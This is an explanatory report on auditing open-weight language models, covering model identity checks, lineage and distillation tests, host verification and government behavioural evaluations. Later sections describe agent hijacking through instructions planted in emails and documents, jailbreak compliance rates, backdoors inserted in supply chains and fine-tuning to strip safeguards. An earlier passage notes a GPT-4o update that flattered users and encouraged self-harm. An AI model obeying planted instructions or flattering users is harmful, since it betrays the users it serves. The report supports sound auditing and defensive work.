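# Interpreting and Auditing Open-Weight Language Models

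## What open weights reveal and what they leave out

An open-weight language model is a text-producing AI system whose trained parameters anyone can download. The parameters, or weights, are numbers set during training that determine what the model computes. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines, modify it or examine its internals. With a closed model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, customers send text to a server and get text back, but they cannot access the weights. Well-known open-weight models include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

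Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models now lag closed ones by only a little over four months. Organisations that put them to serious use therefore have good reason to audit them, which means systematically investigating whether a model has properties that its users or regulators should know about. An auditor has all of the model's weights but hardly any record of how they were produced.

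### How a model gets from text to the next token

A language model repeatedly takes in some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, often of more than 100,000 entries. For each token in the input, the model looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers, thousands long in a large model. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that the model keeps and updates at each position in the text.

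The model then passes these vectors through its layers, of which a large model has dozens. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, so that the vector at "it" can pick up something from the noun that "it" refers to. A feed-forward network then works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an output and adds it on:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output

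Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes a text. They change from one text to the next, while the weights stay the same.

At the end, the model multiplies the final vector entry by entry with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary and adds up the products. The sum is the token's logit. To turn logits into probabilities, the model raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total of all the results, so that the probabilities add up to one.

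Suppose the text is "The capital of France is", the vocabulary has three tokens, and the final vector is (2, −1, 3). If one layer in the middle of the model added (2, 0, 1) to the stream, the final vector without that addition would be (0, −1, 2).

| Token | Its stored vector | Logit | Probability | Logit without the layer | Probability without the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (1, 0, 1) | 2 + 0 + 3 = 5 | 84% | 2 | 42% |
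| Lyon | (0, 0, 1) | 0 + 0 + 3 = 3 | 11% | 2 | 42% |
| the | (0, 1, 1) | 0 − 1 + 3 = 2 | 4% | 1 | 16% |

Paris scores well above Lyon with the layer's addition, but the two tie without it. Someone with the weights can discover this by subtracting the layer's contribution, which someone who sees only the output "Paris" cannot do. In a real model, removing one contribution also disturbs others, because later layers respond to what earlier ones added and the model rescales the vector before scoring it. Still, because the residual stream is a sum, an auditor can examine what each part added to it.

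Software then picks a token, usually at random weighted by the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The same question can therefore get different answers on different runs. A reasoning model works the same way, but it generates a reasoning trace before its answer. This intermediate text may be thousands of tokens long.

The Chinese company Z.ai, describing the design of its GLM-5.4, explained that a standard model runs each layer once, while a looped model reuses layers to refine the same internal vectors (quoted in Willison, 2026). An auditor who refers to "layer 20" of a looped model therefore also has to specify which pass through that layer is meant.

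### Access to the machine and access to its history

Black-box testing evaluates a model using only its outputs on chosen inputs. White-box testing also uses the model's weights and activations. Some cases fall in between, such as closed services that return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text.

Open weights allow both kinds of testing without anyone's permission. An auditor can keep a copy of the model, run a million prompts through it, record every activation and repeat the tests next year on the same weights. With a closed service, the developer can change the model halfway through an audit. Casper, O'Brien and 20 co-authors (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the release of DeepSeek-R1 let outsiders do safety research on a model near the frontier. Their paper is the fullest account so far of what makes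 open-weight models hard to manage.

But even complete white-box access covers only the finished model. Developers build a language model in stages. They first train a base model on trillions of tokens of text, then fine-tune it on smaller sets of examples, and usually finish with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and a reward signal (a score from a person, a program or another model) strengthens the ones that do well. The weights are the result of this process, but they don't include a list of the documents the developer used, the answers it rewarded or the test results that concerned it. An auditor needs the developer's records for that, and an inspector at a closed lab might have all of those records without any access to the weights.

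### Open-weight, open-source and fully open

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also defines open-source AI. Its definition requires the weights, the code for training and running the model, and a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The licence must also let anyone use the model for any purpose. A fully open release includes the training data as well. People often use "open source" more loosely, for any model that can be downloaded.

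| What an auditor might want | Weights-only release | Open source under OSI's definition | Fully open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Code to run the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Code to train the model | Usually no | Yes | Yes |
| Training data | No | A detailed description | Yes, or the means to rebuild them |
| Reward signals | Rarely | Only as far as the description covers them | Often, in varying detail |
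| Safety test results | If the developer chooses | If the developer chooses | If the developer chooses |

As the bottom row shows, none of the three labels requires a developer to publish a safety test, so a model can be very open and still come with no evidence about its risks.

Mozilla's staff checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the data recipe that OSI asks for. In practice, "open" nearly always means that only the weights are released. Apertus is an exception. Mozilla describes how a Swiss public consortium trained this national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, are similar, and the institute also publishes snapshots from the middle of training.

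An auditor can investigate some suspicions more directly when the training data are public. If a model does very well on a medical exam, for example, the auditor may suspect that the exam questions were in its training text. OpenAI published weights and documentation for gpt-oss-120b but no training data. The auditor can still test whether the model completes the questions word for word, or whether its score drops on reworded versions. Both checks are useful, but neither is conclusive. For OLMo or Apertus, the auditor can search the training text for the questions, and can use the OLMo snapshots to see roughly when in training the score jumped. However, a search finds exact copies more easily than paraphrases, and a document's presence in the data does not prove that it caused a given answer.

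Missing data records also weaken developers' safety claims. Many developers filter dangerous material out of the training text so that the model never learns it, but Casper and O'Brien's team found mixed evidence that this works. In some experiments, filtering substantially reduced a model's knowledge of topics related to biological weapons. O'Brien's own group achieved this with less than 1% of the computing used for training, though the filter also removed many harmless documents. A separate test on gpt-oss found filtering ineffective. So far, removing a whole scientific domain has worked better than removing toxic language or examples of compliance with harmful requests. To tell which result applies to a particular model, a reader would need to know how much the developer filtered and how much computing it used to do so. Casper and colleagues found that model cards, the documents developers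 publish alongside their models, often omit these details, so a developer's statement that it filtered harmful data is weak evidence of safety by itself.

### How much developers disclose

The broadest measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and elsewhere score AI companies on 100 indicators. In the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score fell to 40 out of 100, from 58 the year before. This may be partly because the researchers added indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The differences between companies are more informative than the fall in the average. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, those two American companies share nothing about their training data, their models'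 risks or the steps they take to reduce those risks.

Training data and computing power are among the areas where companies disclose least, and auditors of open-weight models cannot get this information from the weights. The companies that do disclose it mostly sell to other businesses. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives the four business-to-business companies about five times as many points on average as the other nine on the indicators for what goes into building a model. A plausible reason is that corporate customers ask for this information. IBM's scored model, Granite 3.3, is open-weight, so a company can release a model's weights and also document the model.

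Companies' reluctance to disclose does not follow national lines either. Seven of the thirteen companies wrote their own transparency reports for the 2025 edition of the Index. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), the Index team had to prepare reports for the other six: Alibaba and DeepSeek from China, Anthropic, Midjourney and xAI from the United States, and Mistral from France.

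The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed safety disclosures for 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to a specific model for 31 of them. Only nine of those models had the result available at or before launch. The firm found no safety disclosure for 813 models, and the remaining 13 had some disclosure but no result for the specific model.

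That record is dismal, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the headline suggests. The count goes back to 2021 and gives old or minor models the same weight as current flagships. It leaves out American developers, so it can't show how much worse Chinese developers are than their American competitors. Some models may also have been tested without the results being published. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated institute, runs safety evaluations that Chinese companies can register for, as the newsletter ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) describes. Most of the results it reports are anonymous, though, so an auditor can't use them to assess a particular model. Practice may be shifting. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, an article in the state-run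 Global Times, reported that DeepSeek had published a policy with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. The policy applies to future models, however, so auditors still need test results for the model they have.

### What developers lose when they release the weights

Some difficulties come from releasing the weights, and publishing more information would not solve them. Casper and O'Brien's team list sixteen unsolved technical problems, sorted by stage of a model's life: selecting the training data, training safeguards that resist tampering, testing the model after deliberate tampering, releasing it in stages, and tracing where copies go and how people use them.

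Developers cannot recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Developers also cannot monitor how people use copies on their own machines or cut off users who break the rules.

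Releasing a model's weights also weakens its safeguards. Many of the protections on a commercial chatbot are separate programs that screen inputs and outputs, and anyone running the weights can switch them off. Protections trained into the weights are harder to remove, but users can still do so by fine-tuning, and thousands of variants with weakened safeguards are already in circulation. Casper and colleagues conclude that anyone can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, and that developers can at best make this tedious. In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Hall (2026) draws a similar lesson about the limits of developer-controlled safeguards from the growing popularity of Chinese models.

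A model's good behaviour on the developer's website is weak evidence that the downloaded weights will behave well, because the website may have filters that the download lacks. A finding about one set of weights also may not hold for a fine-tuned copy.

### Three questions that people confuse

A city housing office might use an open-weight model to read applications and recommend which should go forward. If the model recommends against a family, the family's lawyer, the office's technical staff and the city council may all say they want the model "explained", but mean different things.

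The lawyer wants to know why the model gave this answer, which is a question about one computation on one text. An auditor can change details of the application and rerun the model, or trace the activations, and might find that a six-month gap in the rental history determined the answer.

The technical staff want to know what else the model might do. It may treat applications in Polish more harshly, or obey an instruction hidden in an attached letter. They can learn very little about this from the cause of one refusal. They need to test the model widely and, where possible, search its internals, and even then they will have covered only a small fraction of the inputs it could receive.

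The council wants to know who answers for the decision. That depends on law, contracts and records of who did what, so no measurement of the model can settle it. Open-weight models make the question harder because they often reach the user through a chain of companies, sometimes in different countries. For example, one company trains the base model, another fine-tunes it and a third builds it into a product. Casper and O'Brien's team warn that such chains make it less clear who is accountable, and that a single participant can slip in harmful behaviour, including a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

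Confusing these questions leads to bad purchases. A vendor whose product highlights the words that influenced a decision has answered the lawyer's question at most, and a good score on a safety benchmark only partly answers the technical staff's question. The housing office is still responsible for the family it turned away, and it can be fully responsible for a decision that nobody can explain.

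### When the developer is abroad

Responsibility is much harder to establish when the developer is foreign. Suppose the housing office is American and the model is Chinese. An American court can order an American company to hand over training records and can call its engineers to testify, but the same order against a company in Hangzhou may take effect slowly or not at all. The developer's nationality matters less for compensation, because open-weight licences commonly disclaim all warranties. A user who downloaded a domestic model for free may therefore have little claim against its developer either.

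The developer's legal duties also differ. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), on the World AI Conference in Shanghai, described Chinese frontier labs as generally treating safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority of their own, while Chinese regulators concentrate on information security and on what AI systems are allowed to say. A lab can fully comply with such rules without running the tests that an American hospital or a European bank would want to see. Several people at the conference also argued that American limits on computing power leave Chinese labs with less of it for testing. The labs have an obvious interest in that argument, but it is not absurd, since thorough testing does take computing power.

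A developer's nationality does not change the mathematics. In the example of the French capital, the logit for "Paris" is 5 whoever trained the model, and auditors in the United States and China can compute it equally exactly for Qwen or Llama. Nationality is also not always a clean label, since many Chinese labs first built on Meta's Llama, as Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues note in *Beyond DeepSeek*. When the developer is foreign, an auditor mostly loses access to records, and with them the chance to check a finding against what the engineers knew. The auditor then has to rely more on tests and on the weights. That is a good reason to test more, but a missing record is not evidence of hidden behaviour, and auditors should apply the same tests to an American model that lacks the same records.

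## Confirming which model is under audit

Before running any tests, an auditor has to confirm that the copy on the test machine is the model people will use. Suppose the housing office's vendor audits the version of Qwen it downloaded in March, then processes applications with a compressed copy that runs on a rented server and has different instructions. The audit describes a system that no applicant encounters, and it gives no grounds for saying that its findings hold for the deployed system, though they might.

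Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, split an audit claim into two parts: that some system passed the test, and that the system now in use is the same one. If later readers can't establish the second part, the claim is "unbound". An unbound claim may be true of the system that was tested, but a deployer can't rely on it for the system in use.

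### From the files to the running system

Auditors first check the files by computing each one's digest, a short number that a cryptographic hash function produces from a file of any size. Changing one bit of a file produces a completely different digest, so auditors can treat two copies with the same digest as identical. They should record the digest of every file the software loads, because changes to the vocabulary, settings or chat template can change a model's answers even when the weights stay the same.

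A matching digest does not establish where a file came from, because an attacker who can replace a model on a download page can probably also replace the digest beside it. Digital signatures address this problem. The developer signs the digest with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature identifies the publisher, but the publisher could have signed a backdoored model.

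The auditor also needs the exact version. "Qwen" covers dozens of models, and developers sometimes replace files under an unchanged name. Many developers publish weights through Git, a system that records every revision. Ristea and Mavroudis note that a commit hash is computed from the content and always identifies the same files, whereas branches move with each update and people can move or delete tags. An audit report should therefore give the commit hash as well as the model's name.

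Digests no longer match after a deployer converts the weights to another format or merges an adapter into them. The auditor can then repeat the conversion from the original files and compare the results, or audit the converted files.

The most common conversion is quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the space, but the rounding is coarse. In one common FP8 format, the values that can be stored between 1 and 2 are an eighth apart, so 1.3 becomes 1.25. Software rescales the weights to reduce the error, and most answers stay the same. But when two tokens have nearly equal logits, rounding can change which one the model picks, and one changed token early in a long reasoning trace can lead to a different answer.

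The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, set a good example with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in June 2026. According to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud-based servers instead of querying a service run by Z.ai or another company. It chose the FP8 version over the 16-bit one because Z.ai appeared to serve FP8 to its own users, and it followed Z.ai's recommended settings. It then reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and AIME 2026 (competition mathematics).

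Reproducing published scores is an easy way to check for serious configuration errors. A wrong template or a botched conversion usually lowers scores, so a match makes such an error unlikely. Smaller differences can still go unnoticed. For example, science and maths scores are weak evidence about whether rounding has changed how often a model refuses dangerous requests. CAISI also relied on a listing on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, when it chose FP8, so the choice was an informed guess about what Z.ai serves.

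The next thing to check is the text around the user's question. Software uses a chat template to turn a conversation into one long text for the model to continue, with markers that show whose turn it is. A model with the wrong template often still answers fluently but less well, so the mistake is easy to miss. The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the deployer puts before the conversation, can matter just as much, as can instructions added to a question. For its mathematics tests, CAISI used a short prompt from Z.ai with instructions to explain the answer, state it exactly and give a confidence level. Without it, scores were 5–10% lower, a drop that an auditor who left out the prompt might have wrongly attributed to quantisation.

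CAISI's results apply most directly to people who run GLM-5.2 themselves the way CAISI did. CAISI warned that tests through hosted services might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. A host can filter inputs and outputs, add a hidden system prompt or change how the software picks tokens. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) reports that one model developer's own service applied a presence penalty of about 1.5. This setting subtracts 1.5 from the logit of every token that has already appeared, which typically cuts the odds of repeating it by a factor of about 4.5. The same weights then produce noticeably different text. If applicants will use a hosted service, the auditor has to test that service.

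The last issue is updates, which matter mainly for hosted models. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis repeatedly sent one fixed prompt to six OpenAI model names and recorded the configuration code returned with each of the 69,600 answers. The name with the fewest codes, a dated snapshot that users treat as frozen, returned 37 different ones, and the name with the most returned 223. OpenAI does not document exactly what the codes mean, and some changes may reflect only different hardware, so the results don't prove that the models behaved differently. But an auditor can't use either the name or the code to decide whether last month's audit still applies. A deployer that relies on a host should keep a fixed set of test prompts and rerun them regularly.

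### Where the model came from

An auditor also wants to know a model's ancestry, because published findings about a base model suggest what to look for in its derivatives. Comparing digests can't reveal ancestry, since even one step of fine-tuning changes them.

An auditor who has both models' weights can test directly whether one was derived from the other. Each feed-forward network contains thousands of units, whose order depends on the random initialization. Swapping two units along with their connections leaves the model's outputs unchanged, so there is no reason to expect similar units in the same positions in two models trained from separate random initializations. A fine-tuned model, however, keeps the unit order of the model it was tuned from.

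The auditor measures how closely each unit in one model matches the unit in the same position in the other, then shuffles one model's units at random and measures again, many times over. If the models are unrelated, the original order is just one more shuffle. The probability of seeing such a good match between unrelated models is:

p = (1 + number of shuffles that match at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of shuffles)

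If none of 999 shuffles matches as well as the original order, the p-value is 1 in 1,000. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues used such tests in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) and correctly identified every related pair among 21 open-weight models. A developer who wanted to hide a model's origin could shuffle the units before release, so the researchers also built a version that first works out which units correspond.

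When a company sells a product without releasing its weights, an auditor can examine only its behaviour. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) compares models by their answers when asked for a random number, colour or city, because each model tends to repeat its own particular answers. Bruckner put ten such questions to 165 models in four languages and compared how often each answer came up. Assigning each model to the family of the model with the most similar answers was correct 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance, so a match is only a lead. One flagship model sold under a proprietary brand was statistically indistinguishable from an open-weight Qwen model. An auditor who finds such a match should ask the vendor about it before drawing conclusions.

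In a November 2026 report on Chinese models, the chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party warned that companies can adapt and rename a downloaded model, then build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Sometimes the origin is public, as when Fortune (2026) reported that the American startup Cursor used Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to help build its coding agent Composer 2. An auditor of Composer 2 who knows this can start from what others have found in Kimi.

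### Training on another model's outputs

Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, is much harder to establish. If the student starts from its own random weights, the shuffling test correctly shows no descent. The student's answers may resemble the teacher's, but that could also be because both developers trained on the same web pages, including pages full of chatbot text.

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* summarises the allegations against each company. DeepSeek, for example, had allegedly run organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024, and Z.ai had allegedly extracted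 billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. The agencies described fraudulent accounts and intermediaries that hid where requests came from. They thought the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns.

None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and said that AI companies worldwide, including American ones, commonly use distillation (Associated Press, 2026).

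In July, White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied that Fable had become public only about two weeks before K3's launch, as Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. This timing is a strong objection to the idea that Moonshot built K3 from scratch on Fable's outputs, but a weaker objection to the September advisory. According to an AI-generated summary from Caixin Global (2026), the agencies alleged that Moonshot used the data for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which come late in training and can be short. OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot on 30 September, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. Account logs and training records would be the best evidence on either side,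 but outside auditors do not have them.

American companies also train on Chinese models' outputs. Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune. The US agencies object largely because, they say, Chinese companies broke the American services' terms of use. For a safety audit, it matters more that a model trained on another model's outputs can pick up its behaviors, with or without permission. Auditors should therefore ask both American and Chinese developers which models' outputs they trained on.

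In the advisory, the agencies suggested that AI companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers. An auditor who sends thousands of systematic prompts to a hosted model looks a lot like a distiller and could end up auditing altered answers, a risk that doesn't arise with downloaded weights.

### Testing what a host serves

If a deployer uses an open-weight model through another company's API (a connection through which programs send requests), the auditor can download the same weights and compare the two. The simplest way is to give both copies a benchmark. Suppose the reference copy gets 75% right and the endpoint, the host's version, gets 70%. To find out whether chance could explain the gap, the auditor divides it by its standard error:

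z = (0.75 − 0.70) ÷ √(0.725 × 0.275 × 2/n)

Here n is the number of questions put to each copy, and 0.725 is the accuracy of the two copies combined.

| Questions per copy | Standard error | z | Probability of a gap this large if both copies are equally accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.8 points | 1.8 | About 8% |
| 1,000 | 2.0 points | 2.5 | About 1% |

By the usual standard, a difference is statistically significant if z exceeds 1.96. The 500-question test is inconclusive, since its results are consistent with anything from no loss of accuracy to a drop of about ten points. With 1,000 questions, chance is an unlikely explanation, but the auditor still doesn't know whether a different model, quantisation or a bad template caused the drop.

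This formula assumes a separate random sample of questions for each copy. Using the same questions for both is usually better, because the auditor can then look only at the questions that one copy gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose that, out of 500 shared questions, 45 are answered correctly only by the reference copy and 20 only by the endpoint. The gap is again five points, but z is now (45 − 20) ÷ √65, or about 3.1.

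Moonshot applied a practical version of this idea in 2025 with its K2 Vendor Verifier, which checks for failures that customers care about. It sends the same requests to Moonshot's own service and to other hosts of Kimi K2, then compares how often the model calls an outside tool, such as a search engine, and whether the calls have the right format. Because the verifier treats Moonshot's service as the standard, it cannot detect a fault that the service shares with another host.

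Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared the text itself, which removes the need for questions with right answers. The auditor sends each prompt about ten times to both the reference copy and the endpoint, then counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token or character. The distance between the two copies is:

average match within the reference answers + average match within the endpoint's answers − 2 × average match between the two groups

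If answers within each group match in 12 positions on average, but answers from different groups match in only 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. Identical models would give a distance close to zero. The auditor then repeats the calculation on randomly regrouped answers to see how often chance produces a distance at least this large.

In simulations, the test detected changes such as quantisation and watermarking (hidden statistical marks in the text) with a median probability of 77.4%. Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Every Perplexity endpoint failed, while every Together AI endpoint passed. The paper discloses that co-author Liang co-founded Together AI. Failing the test does not prove fraud, because a host may have used lower precision or made a mistake in its settings.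 Still, some endpoints were as far from the reference as a different model would have been.

A dishonest host could save money more discreetly by sending only a tenth of requests to a cheaper model. This is hard to catch because honest hosts also vary in their settings. *API-TAIL* found that when an adapted version of Model Equality Testing allowed for that variation, it could not detect 10% substitution at all with 200 requests.

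TokenRhythm's alternative uses the open weights to run each of the endpoint's answers through a local copy of the claimed model. The auditor adds up the surprisals of the answer's tokens, where a token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The auditor then subtracts the total expected for text the model generated itself and divides by the standard deviation to get a score for each answer. Next, the auditor finds the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, at which the scores average as close to zero as possible. A host's settings shift all the scores together, so this step removes most of their effect, while an answer from another model still tends to stand out. Finally, the auditor counts the answers that score above 3 and compares the count with those from 16 to 19 honest configurations.

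The method wrongly flagged honest endpoints at most 7% of the time across 26 of them. Its probability of catching a host that answered 10% of requests for Qwen3.8-27B with something else, using 200 requests, depended heavily on the substitute:

| Substitute | Short answers, fixed settings | Longer answers, host's default settings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B from another host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from the developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
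| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |

The test is very good at catching a model from another company, but it can miss the previous version of the same model entirely. In the case where the detection rate was 0%, doubling the number of requests made no difference.

Bruckner's one-word questions offer a cheaper check. With about 120 of them, the test rejects 10.6% of genuine models and accepts 10.6% of impostors. That is accurate enough for routine screening, but not for accusing a host of cheating. Passing the test does not certify a host either, as *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, points out about Model Equality Testing. A test covers only its own prompts, and a host that recognises them can send them to the real model.

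Stronger guarantees need the host's cooperation. With attestation, special hardware signs each answer together with a record of the exact weights and software that produced it. Ristea and Mavroudis consider this the stronger protection, but say the infrastructure for it does not yet exist at commercial scale. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) proposes that the host commit to a compact record of the model's activations before learning which parts the auditor will check. Until hosts offer something like this, a deployer that cannot accept occasional substitution should run the weights on its own machines, where it can check the digests.

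## Testing capabilities, security and safeguards from the outside

Once auditors know which model they have, they can run a behavioural evaluation, which means giving the model tasks and scoring the results. Because this is black-box testing, the same test can compare an open-weight model with a closed one. Governments have published several such evaluations of Chinese models, and these are among the best public evidence on how capable the models are and how easily people can misuse them.

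### How a behavioural evaluation works

The evaluator first chooses a set of tasks. CAISI's CTF-Archive benchmark, for example, has 285 difficult "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to exploit a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden string of text. Software can score each challenge by checking whether the model found the string.

Results on other tasks can depend heavily on what counts as success. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 tasks based on vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. CAISI gives partial credit for up to 16 achievements per task, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses. Scored this way, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected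 users, got 57.2%. Anthropic counted only complete attacks, and the same model produced 56 in 410 attempts, or 14%, as Vonk reports in *Open weights, no brakes* (2026). Other differences in set-up may explain part of the gap.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) repeats its tests because a model's answers vary between runs. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* averages each model's results over five attempts at each of 70 hacking tasks. The average measures how reliable a model is, which is useful to a deployer, but an attacker may need only one success. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

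Evaluators also report error bars. GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of the CTF-Archive challenges, with a standard error of √(0.393 × 0.607 ÷ 285), or 2.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 34% to 45%. The interval accounts only for chance, and small changes in the test set-up may affect the score as much. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points, but the model scored 24% in tests that CAISI and AISI published jointly later that month.

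Finally, interpreting a score requires comparing it with other models' scores. GLM-5.2's 39.3% on CTF-Archive is well below GPT-5.5's 70.5% but above the 32% that CAISI estimated for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The main types of test measure quite different things:

| Test | What the evaluator does | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Sets tasks with checkable results | How much the model can do with a given budget of tokens |
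| Agent hijacking | Hides an attacker's instructions in material the model reads for a user | How often the model carries out the attacker's task |
| Refusal | Asks directly for harmful help | How often the model complies |
| Jailbreaking | Asks again, using wording designed to defeat refusals | How often the model complies anyway |

The right configuration for a model depends on the test. CAISI turns off the external filters on American closed models when it measures capability, so that blocked answers don't lower the scores, but leaves them on when it measures safeguards, because that is how the public would use the models. It runs open-weight models without extra filters in both cases, because that is what someone gets by downloading the weights. The safeguard results therefore compare a complete commercial service with weights alone. This comparison is fair to a deployer choosing between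 the two, but it can't show which developer better trained its model to refuse.

### What CAISI has found

CAISI began its series on Chinese models in September 2025 by comparing three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

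DeepSeek's security results were worse. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three models, were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their material. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The jailbreak figures are easier to use than the hijacking ratio, because a ratio of 12 could mean 1% against 12% or 5% against 60%, and a deployer might accept a 12% risk but not a 60% one.

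In December 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. CAISI's next subject, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was a much stronger model. In May 2026, CAISI published its scores on nine benchmarks, including these six:

| Benchmark | Are the questions public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 97% | 92% | 100% |
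| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive (hacking) | Yes | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | No | 46% | 63% | 79% |

To combine such results, CAISI borrows a method from school testing called item response theory. It gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty, and assumes that:

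probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. It reports abilities on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro got 800 points and GPT-5.5 got 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. V4 Pro's ability was close to that of GPT-5, a model about eight months older, so CAISI concluded that DeepSeek was about eight months behind.

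This single figure combines results that vary a lot. V4 Pro beats Opus 4.6 at mathematics but trails it by 16 points on PortBench, although the method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. CAISI weighted its five subject areas equally, and more weight on mathematics would have shortened the lag. A housing office that needs a model to read letters should look for the benchmarks closest to that job, though none of the nine is very close.

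CAISI's July 2026 report found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The model was never hijacked in CAISI's tests, which had it work in a simulated office with attacks planted in made-up emails, calendar entries and documents. The tests combined four malicious tasks with three places to hide the instructions. For each combination, CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on one set of cases, picked the best, and measured its success on a separate set, so that an attack wouldn't look strong just because it got lucky in the first round.

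CAISI then used an automated system that kept revising its attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed models. The "never hijacked" result therefore applies only to the public attacks. The automated attacks covered only one malicious task and one place to hide the attack.

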